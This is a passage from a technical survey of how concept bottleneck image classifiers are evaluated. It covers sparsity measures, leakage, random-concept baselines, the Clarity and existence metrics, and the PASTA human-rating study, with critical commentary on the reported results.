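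None of the four measures detects when two concepts mean the same thing. For example, one goldfinch explanation in Srivastava and colleagues' comparison includes both "often forming flocks with other goldfinches" and "often forming flocks with other goldfinches and similar small birds". Alshami and colleagues have a separate measure for near-duplicate concepts in models built on sparse autoencoders.

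### Sparse weights and sparse activations

A concept contributes to a class score only if it is active in the image and has a non-zero weight for the class. An explanation can therefore be short because few concepts are active or because few have non-zero weights. Suppose "cat" has non-zero weights for 30 concepts, but a photograph activates only four of them. The chart then has four bars, although all 30 concepts count towards NEC. In a model based on CLIP, nearly every phrase gets some score for every image, so a photograph may activate thousands of concepts. If only five of them have non-zero weights for "cat", the chart has five bars.

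Rao and colleagues' model, DN-CBM, uses a penalty for each kind of sparsity. A sparse autoencoder first learns to rebuild CLIP's activations from 8,192 concepts, with a penalty that keeps most of them inactive in any one image. The researchers name each concept after the closest match among 20,000 common English words. They then train a linear classifier on the concepts, with a separate penalty on the classifier's weights.

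Oikarinen and colleagues standardise the scores, which removes the first kind of sparsity because absent concepts can then contribute too, as "NOT a rosy breast" did for the woodpecker. Srivastava and colleagues examined the top five concepts in explanations of bird photographs and found that 23% were negated in this way for Oikarinen's label-free model and 0.56% for VLG-CBM, which also standardises its scores.

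### Accuracy with five concepts per class

Alshami and colleagues point out that evaluations of bottleneck models often leave out the number of concepts. Srivastava and colleagues try to correct this by comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC). To train their own model, they use a language model to generate concepts for each class and an object detector to find those concepts in the training images. The detections are the training labels for the concept layer.

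They report accuracy at an NEC of 5 and the average over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. For models with sparse final layers, they adjusted the penalty on the weights and then removed the smallest weights until the model reached the target NEC. All the models in the table use the same CLIP network. LaBo is the published bottleneck from the CLIP-QDA comparison, and LM4CV uses a short list of concepts that all classes share. The random model has an untrained concept layer, so its concepts have no meaning.

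| Model | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, average | Birds, NEC 5 | Birds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 59.7% | 62.7% | 60.4% | 66.0% |
| Label-free | 52.9% | 62.2% | 31.4% | 52.7% |
| LaBo | 24.3% | 45.5% | 42.0% | 59.3% |
| LM4CV | 3.8% | 26.7% | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| Random | 18.0% | 39.6% | 25.4% | 40.1% |

On ImageNet, VLG-CBM and the label-free model have nearly the same average accuracy, but VLG-CBM is about seven points more accurate at five concepts per class. The averages include the result at five, so the difference between the columns understates how much accuracy each model lost. With a network that had already learned to classify birds, VLG-CBM's accuracy at five concepts per class was 75.8%, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network, so limiting the concepts reduced accuracy only slightly.

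LM4CV's poor results are partly due to how NEC counts concepts. Every class in LM4CV uses every concept, so an NEC of 5 leaves five concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. VLG-CBM can use a different five for each class, so the whole model can use thousands. Comparing models at the same NEC is a fair way to match the length of their explanations, but not the number of concepts a person would have to learn to understand the whole model.

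Rao and colleagues also found a trade-off in DN-CBM. They varied the settings of the autoencoder and the classifier, and plotted accuracy against the number of concepts needed for 90% of the class score. They could reduce explanations to very few concepts with a small loss of accuracy, but they give no figure for the loss.

A person can check and edit a short list of concepts by hand, which would be impractical with thousands. In another experiment, they trained a model to distinguish land birds from waterbirds, using photographs in which every land bird was on land and every waterbird was on water. They kept only five concepts per class, including "sparrow", "gull", "forest" and "beach". After they removed every concept that wasn't about birds, accuracy on photographs with mixed backgrounds rose from 82.8% to 89.4%.

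### Why meaningless concepts can classify well

The random model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from an average of 39.6% to 18.0% at five concepts per class. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Srivastava and colleagues found that random concepts came close to the best accuracy once the NEC was large.

Suppose a network has two activations, a = 3 and b = 1, and a good classifier computes the score for "cat" as 2a − b = 5. A bottleneck replaces the activations with two concepts called "jurisprudence" and "record", whose scores are a + b = 4 and a − b = 2. If the final layer learns weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the class score is 0.5 × 4 + 1.5 × 2 = 5. These weights reproduce the original classifier for every a and b. A chart of the concepts' contributions would show the exact values, 2 from jurisprudence and 3 from record.

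Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a network has d activations and k random concepts are weighted sums of them, the expected squared error in reproducing a class score is at most

λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²

for k below d, where w holds the original classifier's weights and λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. Once k reaches d, the error is zero. The proof allows the final layer to use all k concepts. With only five per class, it usually can't combine enough random concepts to recover the original classifier, which is why fixing the number of concepts makes accuracy more informative.

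However, an NEC of 5 is not always low enough to keep a random model from scoring well. With the network that had already learned to classify birds, the random model reached 68.9% accuracy at this NEC, and the label-free model only 53.5%. The network's activations probably held so much information about species that even five random mixtures of them were useful. Accuracy at a fixed number of concepts therefore still needs to be compared with a random baseline for the same network.

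In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the way many recent models compute concepts. If one linear layer turns activations into concept scores and another turns the scores into labels, the two layers are equivalent to a single linear layer. The model can then learn the same classifier it would have learned without a bottleneck, whatever the concepts are called. Linear bottlenecks reached over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, when their concepts were words from a Wikipedia article on Roman law or random strings such as "yeoxs".

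CBM-Suite computes the concept scores with two linear layers and sets negative values between them to zero, which prevents the final classifier from undoing the concept layer by simple arithmetic. With this change, replacing relevant concepts with random words lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points.

This makes the choice of concepts matter, but it doesn't eliminate leakage. The model reached 85.5% accuracy with relevant concepts, so it must have kept about 60% with random words, far above the 1% expected from guessing. Tapli and colleagues call for further tests of leakage in their model.

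They also propose a check, run before training, that measures how sparsely a set of concepts responds to images. For each image, they take the 100 strongest concept scores, convert them to probabilities pᵢ, and compute the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where lower is better. On ImageNet100 the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. These values correspond to about 39, 90 and 96 equally strong concepts. On the bird photographs the relevant concepts scored 4.31, equivalent to 74 concepts, so the check separates good concepts from bad ones less clearly there.

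### What a short chart can leave out

Showing only the top five concepts makes a long explanation easier to read, but the model still uses the rest. Suppose a model gives "cat" a score of 4.0 and "fox" a score of 3.2. The five largest contributions to "cat" add up to 1.0, and another 300 concepts contribute 0.01 each. For "fox", the top five add up to 1.2 and the remaining concepts to 2.0. If each class had a chart of its top five concepts, the chart for "cat" would leave out three quarters of its score, and someone comparing the two charts would expect the model to answer "fox".

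Real explanations can leave out even more. For one bird photograph in Srivastava and colleagues' comparison, LaBo's top five concepts contributed 0.02 each and the rest contributed 41.25 in total, so the five concepts on the chart accounted for about 0.2% of the score. For the same photograph, the label-free model's top five concepts accounted for 63%.

To measure how much the missing concepts matter, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class and checked how many predictions changed on the bird dataset. The share was 49% for the label-free model, 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV. It was only 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which was bound to do well because it already had about five weights per class. The other results are a good reason to distrust a chart of the top five concepts, though the test is harsher than leaving concepts off a chart. It keeps the same five concepts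 for every image of a class, whereas a chart can show a different five for each image. When Shi and colleagues chose concepts separately for each image, their model kept almost all its accuracy with only three.

A simple safeguard is to add one bar for the sum of all the other concepts, as Srivastava and colleagues do. Training the model to use few concepts is a stronger safeguard, because the chart can then show everything that contributes to the class score.

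### Concept-Efficient Accuracy

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that controlling NEC requires changes to training. They propose Concept-Efficient Accuracy (CEA), which combines accuracy and the number of concepts after training is finished:

CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^β

Here m is the number of concepts in the model, and k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could distinguish all the classes. For 200 bird species, k is 8, because seven yes-or-no answers give only 128 combinations and eight give 256. β controls the penalty for extra concepts, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.25.

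A bird classifier with 80% accuracy and 64 concepts gets a CEA of 67%, since log₈ 64 = 2 and 0.80 / 2^0.25 = 0.67. A model with 4,096 concepts would need 95% accuracy to get the same CEA.

Zhao and colleagues compared nine models on 11 datasets. Their own model, PS-CBM, merges concepts that respond to the same images and shares them only among the classes they describe. The table gives averages for six of the nine models.

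| Model | Accuracy | Concepts | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS-CBM | 78.3% | 545 | 59.0% |
| DN-CBM | 77.3% | 8,192 | 53.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.2% | 732 | 57.0% |
| LM4CV | 73.4% | 873 | 56.4% |
| LaBo | 72.8% | 7,900 | 51.6% |
| Res-CBM | 71.8% | 291 | 56.7% |

PS-CBM comes first on both measures, but DN-CBM drops from second in accuracy to sixth of nine in CEA. That drop depends on β. For a task with 100 classes, these averages would put DN-CBM ahead of VLG-CBM if β were below about 0.09. Zhao and colleagues give no evidence from users that 0.25 is the right penalty for an extra concept.

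CEA is also a poor measure of an explanation's length, because it counts every concept in the model. A model with 8,192 concepts might use five for each image, while one with 64 might use all of them every time. The first model's explanations would be easier to read, but the second would have a higher CEA at equal accuracy. For a task with two classes, k is 1, so the logarithm in the formula is undefined. A model with fewer than k concepts gets a CEA higher than its accuracy, although it could distinguish all the classes only if its concept scores held more than yes-or-no answers.

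NEC and CEA can both reward a model for putting information about the class into a few concepts. VLG-CBM and PS-CBM mark a concept as present in a training image only if it is on the list for that image's class. If the list for a species doesn't mention a red beak, its photographs count as lacking one even when the beak is visibly red. The model can therefore learn a "red or orange beak" score that recognises particular species. In an example from one of these two models, given by Zhao and colleagues, that concept contributed 11.40 to the class score and the next four contributed 0.10 altogether. The chart of contributions is short and complete, but beak colour alone can't identify one species among 200, so the score probably carries much more information than its name suggests.

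## The Clarity study, which tested sparsity against human trust

A chart of five concepts is easy to read, but it misleads the reader if the concepts have the wrong names, and none of the sparsity measures would detect that. Panousis and Marcos argue that a bottleneck model can be accurate and sparse even though most of the concepts it names are absent from the picture. To measure this problem directly, they propose a score called Clarity, which is low for such models.

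### Precision and Clarity

Panousis and Marcos used the bird photographs, in which people had marked each of 312 attributes as present or absent, and a set of scene photographs with 102 attributes. Some of their models score concepts by using CLIP to compare the photograph with each attribute's name, and others use a layer trained on the human attribute labels. Another component then switches on a few concepts for each photograph, and the classifier can use only those. This component learns from the class labels and a penalty on active concepts, so its training doesn't directly reward choosing concepts that are present in the photograph.

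Concept precision is the share of active concepts that are present in the photograph according to the human labels. For a photograph of a cactus wren, one model activated 12 concepts, of which 6 were correct, a precision of 0.50. Another activated 27, of which 2 were correct, a precision of 0.07.

Clarity is the harmonic mean of precision, sparsity (here the share of inactive concepts) and classification accuracy:

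Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low. The table shows three of the bird models.

| Source of concept scores | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer trained on attribute labels | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, same selection method | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.182 | 0.38 |
| CLIP, most accurate version | 83.2% | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 |

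The first model's Clarity is 3 / (1.035 + 1.859 + 1.290) = 0.72. This model switches on about 11 concepts per photograph, and about 6 of them are correct. The second model is almost as accurate and sparse, but only 2 or 3 of its about 14 concepts are correct. The third is the most accurate and switches on about 51 concepts, of which about 8 are correct. An ordinary average would give the third model 0.61, not far below the first model's 0.76, but its Clarity is less than half the first model's.

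These results support the main claim. A typical bird in this dataset has about 30 of the 312 attributes, so a model that picked concepts at random would have a precision of about 0.10. The CLIP-based models have only slightly higher precision, yet they classify birds well.

The comparison favours the first model in one respect, because its concept layer learned from the same kind of labels that the researchers used to grade it. Panousis and Marcos also tested older designs with the 312 attribute names. Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free model had a precision of 0.169, but its designers intended it for longer, machine-written concept lists. For these older designs, Panousis and Marcos also counted a concept as active if its contribution was large, whether positive or negative, so a correct "NOT a rosy breast" could count as an error.

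### Why ordinary concept accuracy misleads

Researchers often report concept accuracy, the share of all present-or-absent judgments that are correct. If a bird has 30 of 312 attributes, a model that calls every attribute absent is right about the other 282 and has a concept accuracy of 90.4%.

The first model in the table scored 90.2%. It made about 5 mistakes by naming absent attributes and about 24 by leaving out present ones, which is close to the 30 mistakes a model would make by naming nothing. The second model scored 87.1%, only three points lower, although its precision was a third as high. Precision separates the two because it doesn't count the hundreds of attributes that both models correctly leave out.

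Precision also ignores attributes that the bird has but the explanation omits. That is reasonable because an explanation doesn't have to describe the whole bird, but it means a model could get high precision by listing only a few obvious attributes. Clarity limits this strategy by including classification accuracy, since a few obvious attributes seldom identify a species.

### Whether shorter lists have better names

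Panousis and Marcos found that precision generally rose with sparsity. In their simplest test, they kept only the highest-scoring concepts in each photograph.

| Concepts kept | Accuracy, trained layer | Precision, trained layer | Accuracy, CLIP | Precision, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.6% | 0.80 | 21.7% | 0.22 |
| 8 | 34.1% | 0.75 | 28.2% | 0.21 |
| 16 | 47.8% | 0.68 | 34.2% | 0.19 |
| 32 | 60.7% | 0.55 | 43.2% | 0.17 |
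| 64 | 70.8% | 0.38 | 50.6% | 0.14 |

Shortening the list from 64 concepts to 4 doubled the precision of the model with the trained layer but greatly reduced its accuracy. It helped the CLIP-based model much less, and even that model's four highest-scoring concepts were correct only about a fifth of the time. Sparsity therefore can't make up for scores that don't track the concepts they are named after.

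With learned selection, the CLIP-based model reached 76.4% accuracy using about 14 concepts, compared with 43.2% using its 32 highest-scoring concepts. Its precision hardly changed. The selection component had evidently learned to choose concepts that distinguish species, whether or not those concepts were visible.

Clarity depends little on sparsity in this range. Cutting the most accurate CLIP-based model's list from 51 concepts to 11, with everything else unchanged, would raise its Clarity by less than 0.01. Doubling the model's precision would raise its Clarity to about 0.53.

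### What people trusted

In the human study, 50 participants each looked at explanations of 30 bird photographs. Each explanation listed up to 70 active concepts with their contributions, in green if they supported the model's answer and red if they opposed it. Participants judged from the concepts whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). Panousis and Marcos called a model's average rating its trust score and compared it with several measures of the model.

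| Measure | Correlation with trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.0005 |
| Ordinary average of the three parts | 0.91 | 0.0016 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 | 0.24 |

Although the participants gave about 1,500 ratings, each of these correlations has only eight data points, one per model. A correlation of 0.63 has a p-value of 0.09 only with eight data points, and the researchers' 800 explanations of 100 photographs also come to eight per photograph. With so few models, the results for sparsity and accuracy could easily be due to chance, so the negative correlation doesn't show that people distrust accurate models.

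The study also does not show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. With eight models, precision's correlation of 0.94 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.70 to 0.99, which includes Clarity's 0.97. Panousis and Marcos also calculated Clarity without sparsity, and its correlation with trust was the same, so sparsity did not improve the prediction. They still consider sparsity necessary to keep explanations manageable.

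The models also fell into two groups. Those with a trained concept layer averaged 0.56 on Clarity and 0.79 on trust, while the CLIP-based ones averaged 0.25 and −0.03. If each group had four models and people had trusted all the models within a group equally, the correlation between Clarity and trust would still be about 0.95. The study gives good evidence that people prefer explanations whose concepts match the bird, but little evidence that Clarity can rank models within a group.

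A high trust score also doesn't mean that participants judged the predictions correctly. A participant who answered "almost sure it's right" every time would give every model the maximum trust score without noticing any mistakes. One would have to compare the ratings of correct and wrong predictions to find out whether an explanation helps people spot mistakes.

Panousis and Marcos conclude that people can't reliably judge a model's correctness when Clarity is low, but average ratings don't test this. Ratings for the CLIP-based models averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 1.38, so participants gave many definite answers in both directions rather than all answering "I can't tell". Those answers may or may not have matched the models' mistakes.

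### Whether the top concept is in the picture

Other researchers have found misnamed concepts with different methods. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add a concept layer to a trained network. They used example photographs to find a direction for each of 112 bird attributes, much as earlier researchers had done for "striped", and trained a linear classifier on the resulting scores.

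The study's existence metric is the share of an explanation's top concepts that the human labels mark as present, which is precision restricted to the top of the list. The concept with the largest contribution was present in only 49% of the test photographs, and in 55% of the photographs the model classified correctly. For the top five concepts, the metric averaged 41% over all photographs.

When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by their scores alone, the top concept was present 84% of the time, so most of the failures appeared after the scores were multiplied by the classifier's weights. Some of these failures may be legitimate negative evidence. The top concept for an American redstart, which has a black throat, was "white throat". As with the woodpecker's missing rosy breast, "NOT a white throat" might have been a true and useful explanation, but a chart that leaves out the "NOT" would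 still mislead its reader.

The study's location metric checks whether a concept's heatmap covers the right part of the bird. It uses the most strongly highlighted twelfth of the photograph and tests whether that region contains the marked centre of the body part. For the top concept, it did 13% of the time, compared with about 8% for a region of the same size placed at random. When the region was enlarged to half the photograph, the figure was 59%, compared with 50% by chance. Birds tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so even this small advantage could come from the heatmap finding the bird rather than the part.

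A third metric, which is harder to interpret, measures the similarity between a concept's weights across all 200 species and the human labels. "Black eye" scored −0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. But adding the same constant to a concept's weight for every species can change the similarity a lot without changing any prediction, because all the class scores rise or fall equally. If nearly all species have black eyes, the score mostly reflects this arbitrary constant.

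Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as "sanity checks" and say that they don't directly measure how useful an explanation is.

### Hiding the named part

Even when a concept is present in an image, its score can depend on something else. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) by blacking out part of an image and measuring how much a concept's score changed. If the "tail colour" score depends on the tail, hiding the tail should change it a lot, and hiding an unrelated part should hardly change it.

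| Model and images | Change when the named part is hidden | Change when an unrelated part is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free bottleneck, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CEM, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Standard bottleneck, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Standard bottleneck, drawn shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |

On the bird images, hiding the right body part had almost the same effect as hiding the wrong one. In one example, the model predicted the tail's colour correctly with the tail blacked out, which Raman and colleagues attribute to it inferring the colour from the head or body. This is stronger evidence than the saliency maps that highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern", because it comes from changing the image. It isn't conclusive, since each mask stopped where another body part was closer, so part of a long tail might have remained visible.

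The drawn shapes help explain the result. In those images, the shape in one position gives no information about the shape in another, and the model mostly used the right region. On real birds, however, one part often predicts another. Raman and colleagues prove that when concepts are closely correlated, a model can accurately predict one from the others alone. They also found that concept scores depended less on unrelated features when the training images contained more combinations of concepts.

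Some of the problem remains even when the concepts are independent. The researchers searched for the most damaging change outside a shape's region and could push that shape's concept score from one extreme to the other, even though the model classified every ordinary drawing correctly. Such changes may never occur by accident, so the masking results are a better guide to how the model behaves on ordinary images.

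### Concept labels from machines

Many newer bottlenecks learn from another AI model's labels instead of expert labels. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of label in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They gave every model the same concept names, taken from the expert labels, so a difference between models couldn't come from a better list of concepts.

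The quality of the machine labels varied with the images. Grounding DINO, the object detector behind VLG-CBM, had an average precision of 0.97 on birds, 0.56 on celebrity faces and 0.18 on computer-drawn objects. The bird score may be inflated if the researchers kept VLG-CBM's usual filter, which accepts only concepts on the list for the image's class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies this filter as a source of leakage in VLG-CBM.

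Debole and colleagues then measured the trained models. In the table, label F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses. Concept AUC measures how well a concept's score separates images with the concept from images without it. The standard model learned from expert labels, while the others learned from machine labels.

| Images | Model | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage |
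|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | Label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Faces | Standard | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | Label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Faces | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Drawn objects | Standard | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Drawn objects | Label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Drawn objects | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

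The label-free model came close to the standard model's label score on birds and beat it on faces, but its concepts were much worse in both cases. The concept values are strange, because an AUC of 0.5 is usually chance, so 0.25 would mean that birds without an attribute usually scored higher than birds with it. Panousis and Marcos measured CLIP's AUC on bird attributes at 0.54 to 0.57, slightly above chance. It is safer to use the values in the table only to compare models on the same images.

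To measure leakage, the researchers sorted the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. They then trained pairs of linear classifiers on the first concept, the first two, and so on. One classifier in each pair used the true concept labels and the other used the model's concept scores. Leakage is the average amount by which the classifiers using scores outperformed those using true labels, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. On the face images, a few nearly irrelevant concepts should help little in predicting gender, which was the task. Yet even the standard model, trained on expert labels, had a leakage of 0.41, and VLG-CBM's was 0.92.

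A model can have low leakage even if its concepts have the wrong names. The label-free model had almost none on birds despite its poor concepts, because the measure counts only information beyond what the true attributes provide, and those attributes already identify species fairly well. Debole and colleagues point out that models that predict the label badly also tend to get low values, which may explain VLG-CBM's 0.06 on the drawn objects.

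*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that consistent errors in machine labels matter more than random ones, which can cancel out over many images. If the labelling model always marks "sky" and "clouds" as present together, the bottleneck can't learn to distinguish them. The paper also warns about learning concepts from one set of photographs and applying them to another in which they look different. It suggests training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart, and trusting the concept scores less if the classifier succeeds.

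### Why deletion can't detect a wrong name

A deletion score does not depend on the concepts' names. Renaming "pointy ears" as "has wheels" in the earlier cat example would leave the deletion area, the Gini index and SURF's rebuilt class score unchanged.

Concept names matter earlier in a CLIP-based model, because CLIP uses them to compute the concept scores. Replacing "pointy ears" with "has wheels" before training would produce a different model with different contributions. But a deletion test would still compare those contributions only with the new model's output. If the score for "has wheels" happened to separate cats from dogs, deleting it would damage the prediction, and the explanation would do well on the test.

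To detect a wrong name, a test needs outside information about what the name refers to. Clarity and the existence metric use human labels, and the location metric uses marked body parts. Raman and colleagues' masks show that deletion can also work if the researcher deletes what the concept names, such as the tail, and measures the concept's score instead of the class score.

### Checking names without expert labels

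Most datasets have no attribute labels for each image, so Clarity can't be calculated on them. *CFM* (2026), which introduces a model that describes images with named concepts, uses GPT-5 mini as a judge instead. For each photograph, the judge checked whether the model's ten highest-ranked concepts were present. It marked them as present 42.8 percentage points more often than concepts drawn at random from the model's own list. The random draw is a useful control because a list full of common objects would score well even with a poor ranking. However, the judge can make mistakes, and the test doesn't measure how much each concept contributes to a classification.

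De Santis and colleagues treat a concept's name as a hypothesis. They extract concepts from a trained network with a sparse autoencoder and have GPT-4.1 name each one after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, and they train a new concept layer on those marks. Even if the name was slightly wrong for the original concept, the new layer can learn to score images according to that name. They also spread the images across classes, which makes it harder for a concept to become a substitute for one class.

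Short concept lists make it practical to check each concept's name more thoroughly. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that selects only the few dozen concepts a task needs. An AI agent can then generate or edit images to test, for example, whether a concept responds to an object's colour or its shape, and a person can review the results. The reviewer might also notice when a correctly named concept is a poor reason for the prediction, as grass was for the cow detector.

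## The PASTA study, which collected human ratings of explanations

Participants in the Clarity study saw only concept explanations of birds. For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) collected about 633,000 ratings of both concept explanations and saliency maps in a dataset called PASTA (Perceptual Assessment System for Explanation of Artificial Intelligence). Several of the researchers had earlier run the CLIP-QDA deletion test, which involved no human judges.

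### The images and the six questions

The PASTA study used 250 images from each of four datasets. Two were photograph datasets from the CLIP-QDA study, Cats/Dogs/Cars and PASCAL-Part. The other two were COCO photographs sorted by type of place, such as "workplace", and pictures of monuments in four architectural styles.

PASTA applied 20 explanation methods to seven classifiers. Not every method works with every classifier, so this gave 46 combinations, of which 38 produce saliency maps and 8 produce lists of concepts with their importances. For each image, annotators rated about 21 of the 46 explanations. Five people answered six questions about each explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5.

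| Question | What the annotators judged | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the explanation matches how they would explain the predicted class | High |
| 2 | Whether they can trust the explanation | High |
| 3 | Whether it is easy to understand | High |
| 4 | Whether people of any age, gender, country or culture could understand it | High |
| 5 | How much it changes after a slight change to the image that leaves the prediction the same | Low |
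| 6 | How much it changes after a strong change to the image that alters the prediction | High |

None of these questions measures faithfulness. The annotators saw an image, a prediction and an explanation, so they could not check what the classifier had computed. The first question measures plausibility, meaning agreement with human expectations. DFKI, a German AI research centre, makes the same distinction in its catalogue of evaluation methods, noting that human-annotated datasets usually test plausibility rather than fidelity to the model.

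Annotators answered the second question, which might seem closer to faithfulness, almost exactly as they answered the first. The average ratings for the two questions differ by 0.02 points or less in nearly all of the 46 combinations. Annotators apparently trusted an explanation to the extent that it agreed with their own. The procedure may have encouraged this, because before rating anything they had to describe in their own words why the image looked like the predicted class and mark the relevant part of the image.

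### Whether people preferred saliency maps

Kazmierczak and colleagues report that people tended to prefer saliency maps to concept explanations on the first five questions. The averages in their appendix, which give each combination of method and classifier equal weight, barely show this preference.

| Question | Saliency maps | Concept explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Matches own explanation | 2.83 | 2.84 |
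| 2. Trust | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| 3. Easy to understand | 3.48 | 3.40 |
| 4. Understandable to many people | 3.46 | 3.38 |
| 5. Change after a slight edit (lower is better) | 2.62 | 2.59 |
| 6. Change after a strong edit | 4.50 | 4.41 |

No gap is larger than 0.1 points on a five-point scale. The researchers' comparison may give more weight to some combinations, since annotators didn't rate all of them equally often. The difference was clearer in an earlier version of the study, in which 15 annotators rated 147 explanations each and saliency maps averaged 2.47 on the first question, compared with 2.12 for concept explanations. The preference for saliency maps is therefore weak evidence against concept explanations.

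The choice of classifier made a much bigger difference. On the first question, saliency maps averaged about 3.1 for ResNet-50, 2.7 for CLIP and 2.6 for ViT-B, a transformer. FullGrad, which combines gradients from many layers, got the highest rating of all, 3.50, with ResNet-50 but only 2.28 with ViT-B. People would therefore seem to prefer saliency maps to concept explanations if the comparison used only the saliency maps for ResNet-50, but the reverse if it used only those for ViT-B.

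Ratings of concept explanations also varied widely. For the CLIP-QDA classifier, SHAP's concept rankings averaged 3.09 on the first question. The classifier's own counterfactual explanations, which show how concept scores would have to change to alter the prediction, averaged 2.20.

Any preference for saliency maps could be due to presentation. A saliency map shows the photograph overlaid with colours, while a concept explanation is a list to read and compare with the photograph. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that the maps may take less mental effort, but leave the psychology to future research. They also attribute the result for the sixth question to presentation, because changes are less noticeable when a heatmap is laid over an image.

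Deep Feature Factorization, one of the better-rated methods, splits a network's activations into parts, much as concept extraction does, and shows them as a heatmap. It averaged between 3.03 and 3.41 on the first question, depending on the classifier. This suggests that people don't object to factorised activations when these are shown on the picture.

The vocabulary may also have lowered the ratings of the concept explanations. For monuments, the 15 concepts included "serliana", "solomonic column" and "ogee arch", which few people without training in architecture would know. For cats, the 39 concepts included "stern", "locomotive" and "chain wheel". A rater who disliked such an explanation might have liked one that used a better list of concepts.

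The study can't separate these causes, because the saliency maps and the concept explanations mostly described different classifiers. A cleaner experiment would show the same top concepts from one bottleneck model in two ways, as a list and as labels on the relevant parts of the photograph.

### A network that predicts the ratings

Collecting ratings for every new method would be expensive, so the researchers trained a network to predict them and called its output the PASTA-score. For a saliency map, they lay the heatmap over the photograph and pass the result through the image encoder of CLIP or a similar model, such as SigLIP. For a concept explanation, they list the 15 most important concepts in order and pass the list through the text encoder. A small network then estimates the most common of the five human ratings from the resulting numbers and the predicted class.

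The table gives rank correlations with that most common rating. The predicted scores come from the SigLIP version.

| Question | Predicted score | Single annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Matches own explanation | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2. Trust | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 3. Easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 4. Understandable to many people | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 5. Change after a slight edit | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| 6. Change after a strong edit | 0.20 | 0.79 |

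The right-hand column overstates how well two people agree, because it compares a randomly chosen annotator's rating with the most common of the five ratings for the same explanation, and those five include the annotator's own. Even so, the predicted score is a much poorer guide than a person's rating. It has some value for the first two questions and little for the rest.

The researchers tested the network on images and combinations of method and classifier that were absent from its training. They did not hold out whole methods, so the network could train on one classifier's heatmaps from GradCAM, a widely used saliency method based on gradients, and be tested on another classifier's GradCAM heatmaps. In a preprint, Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the score with an existing benchmark of human expectations, using three saliency methods, and describe the rankings as consistent. Both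 ranked Guided Backpropagation last, but the benchmark put RISE clearly ahead of GradCAM, while the predicted scores put GradCAM slightly ahead, at 3.15 to 3.11.

The network's inputs don't include the classifier's activations or class scores, so its score can't measure whether an explanation is faithful. For concept explanations, the inputs don't include the photograph either. Suppose two photographs of cats produce the same list of concepts, starting with "ear" and "eye", but one cat has its back to the camera. The two explanations get the same score, although a person would notice that this cat's eyes aren't visible. The PASTA-score therefore can't detect the fault that Clarity was designed to measure.

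### Ratings compared with faithfulness, stability and sparsity

Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the ratings with computed measures of quality, but only for saliency maps. They say bottleneck models don't support the input changes the measures require. They could have included concept explanations in the comparison, since their earlier deletion test had scored such explanations of the same CLIP-QDA classifier.

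The PASTA study's main measure of faithfulness combines a keep-only test with a remove-only test. It resembles the pair of tests that Shi and colleagues ran on concepts, but it alters pixels. The PASTA researchers tried several replacements for those pixels, including noise, black patches and the imputation used in ROAD. Human ratings correlated only weakly with the version of the measure that used ROAD's imputation, and the researchers concluded that human judgments and computed measures capture different aspects of an explanation.

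The appendix also gives average scores for each of the 38 saliency combinations. Correlating these averages with the average ratings on the first question gives the following results.

| Computed measure | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness, using ROAD | 0.48 |
| Instability, or how much the map changes when noise is added to the image | −0.65 |
| Sparseness, or how concentrated the map is in a few pixels | −0.29 |

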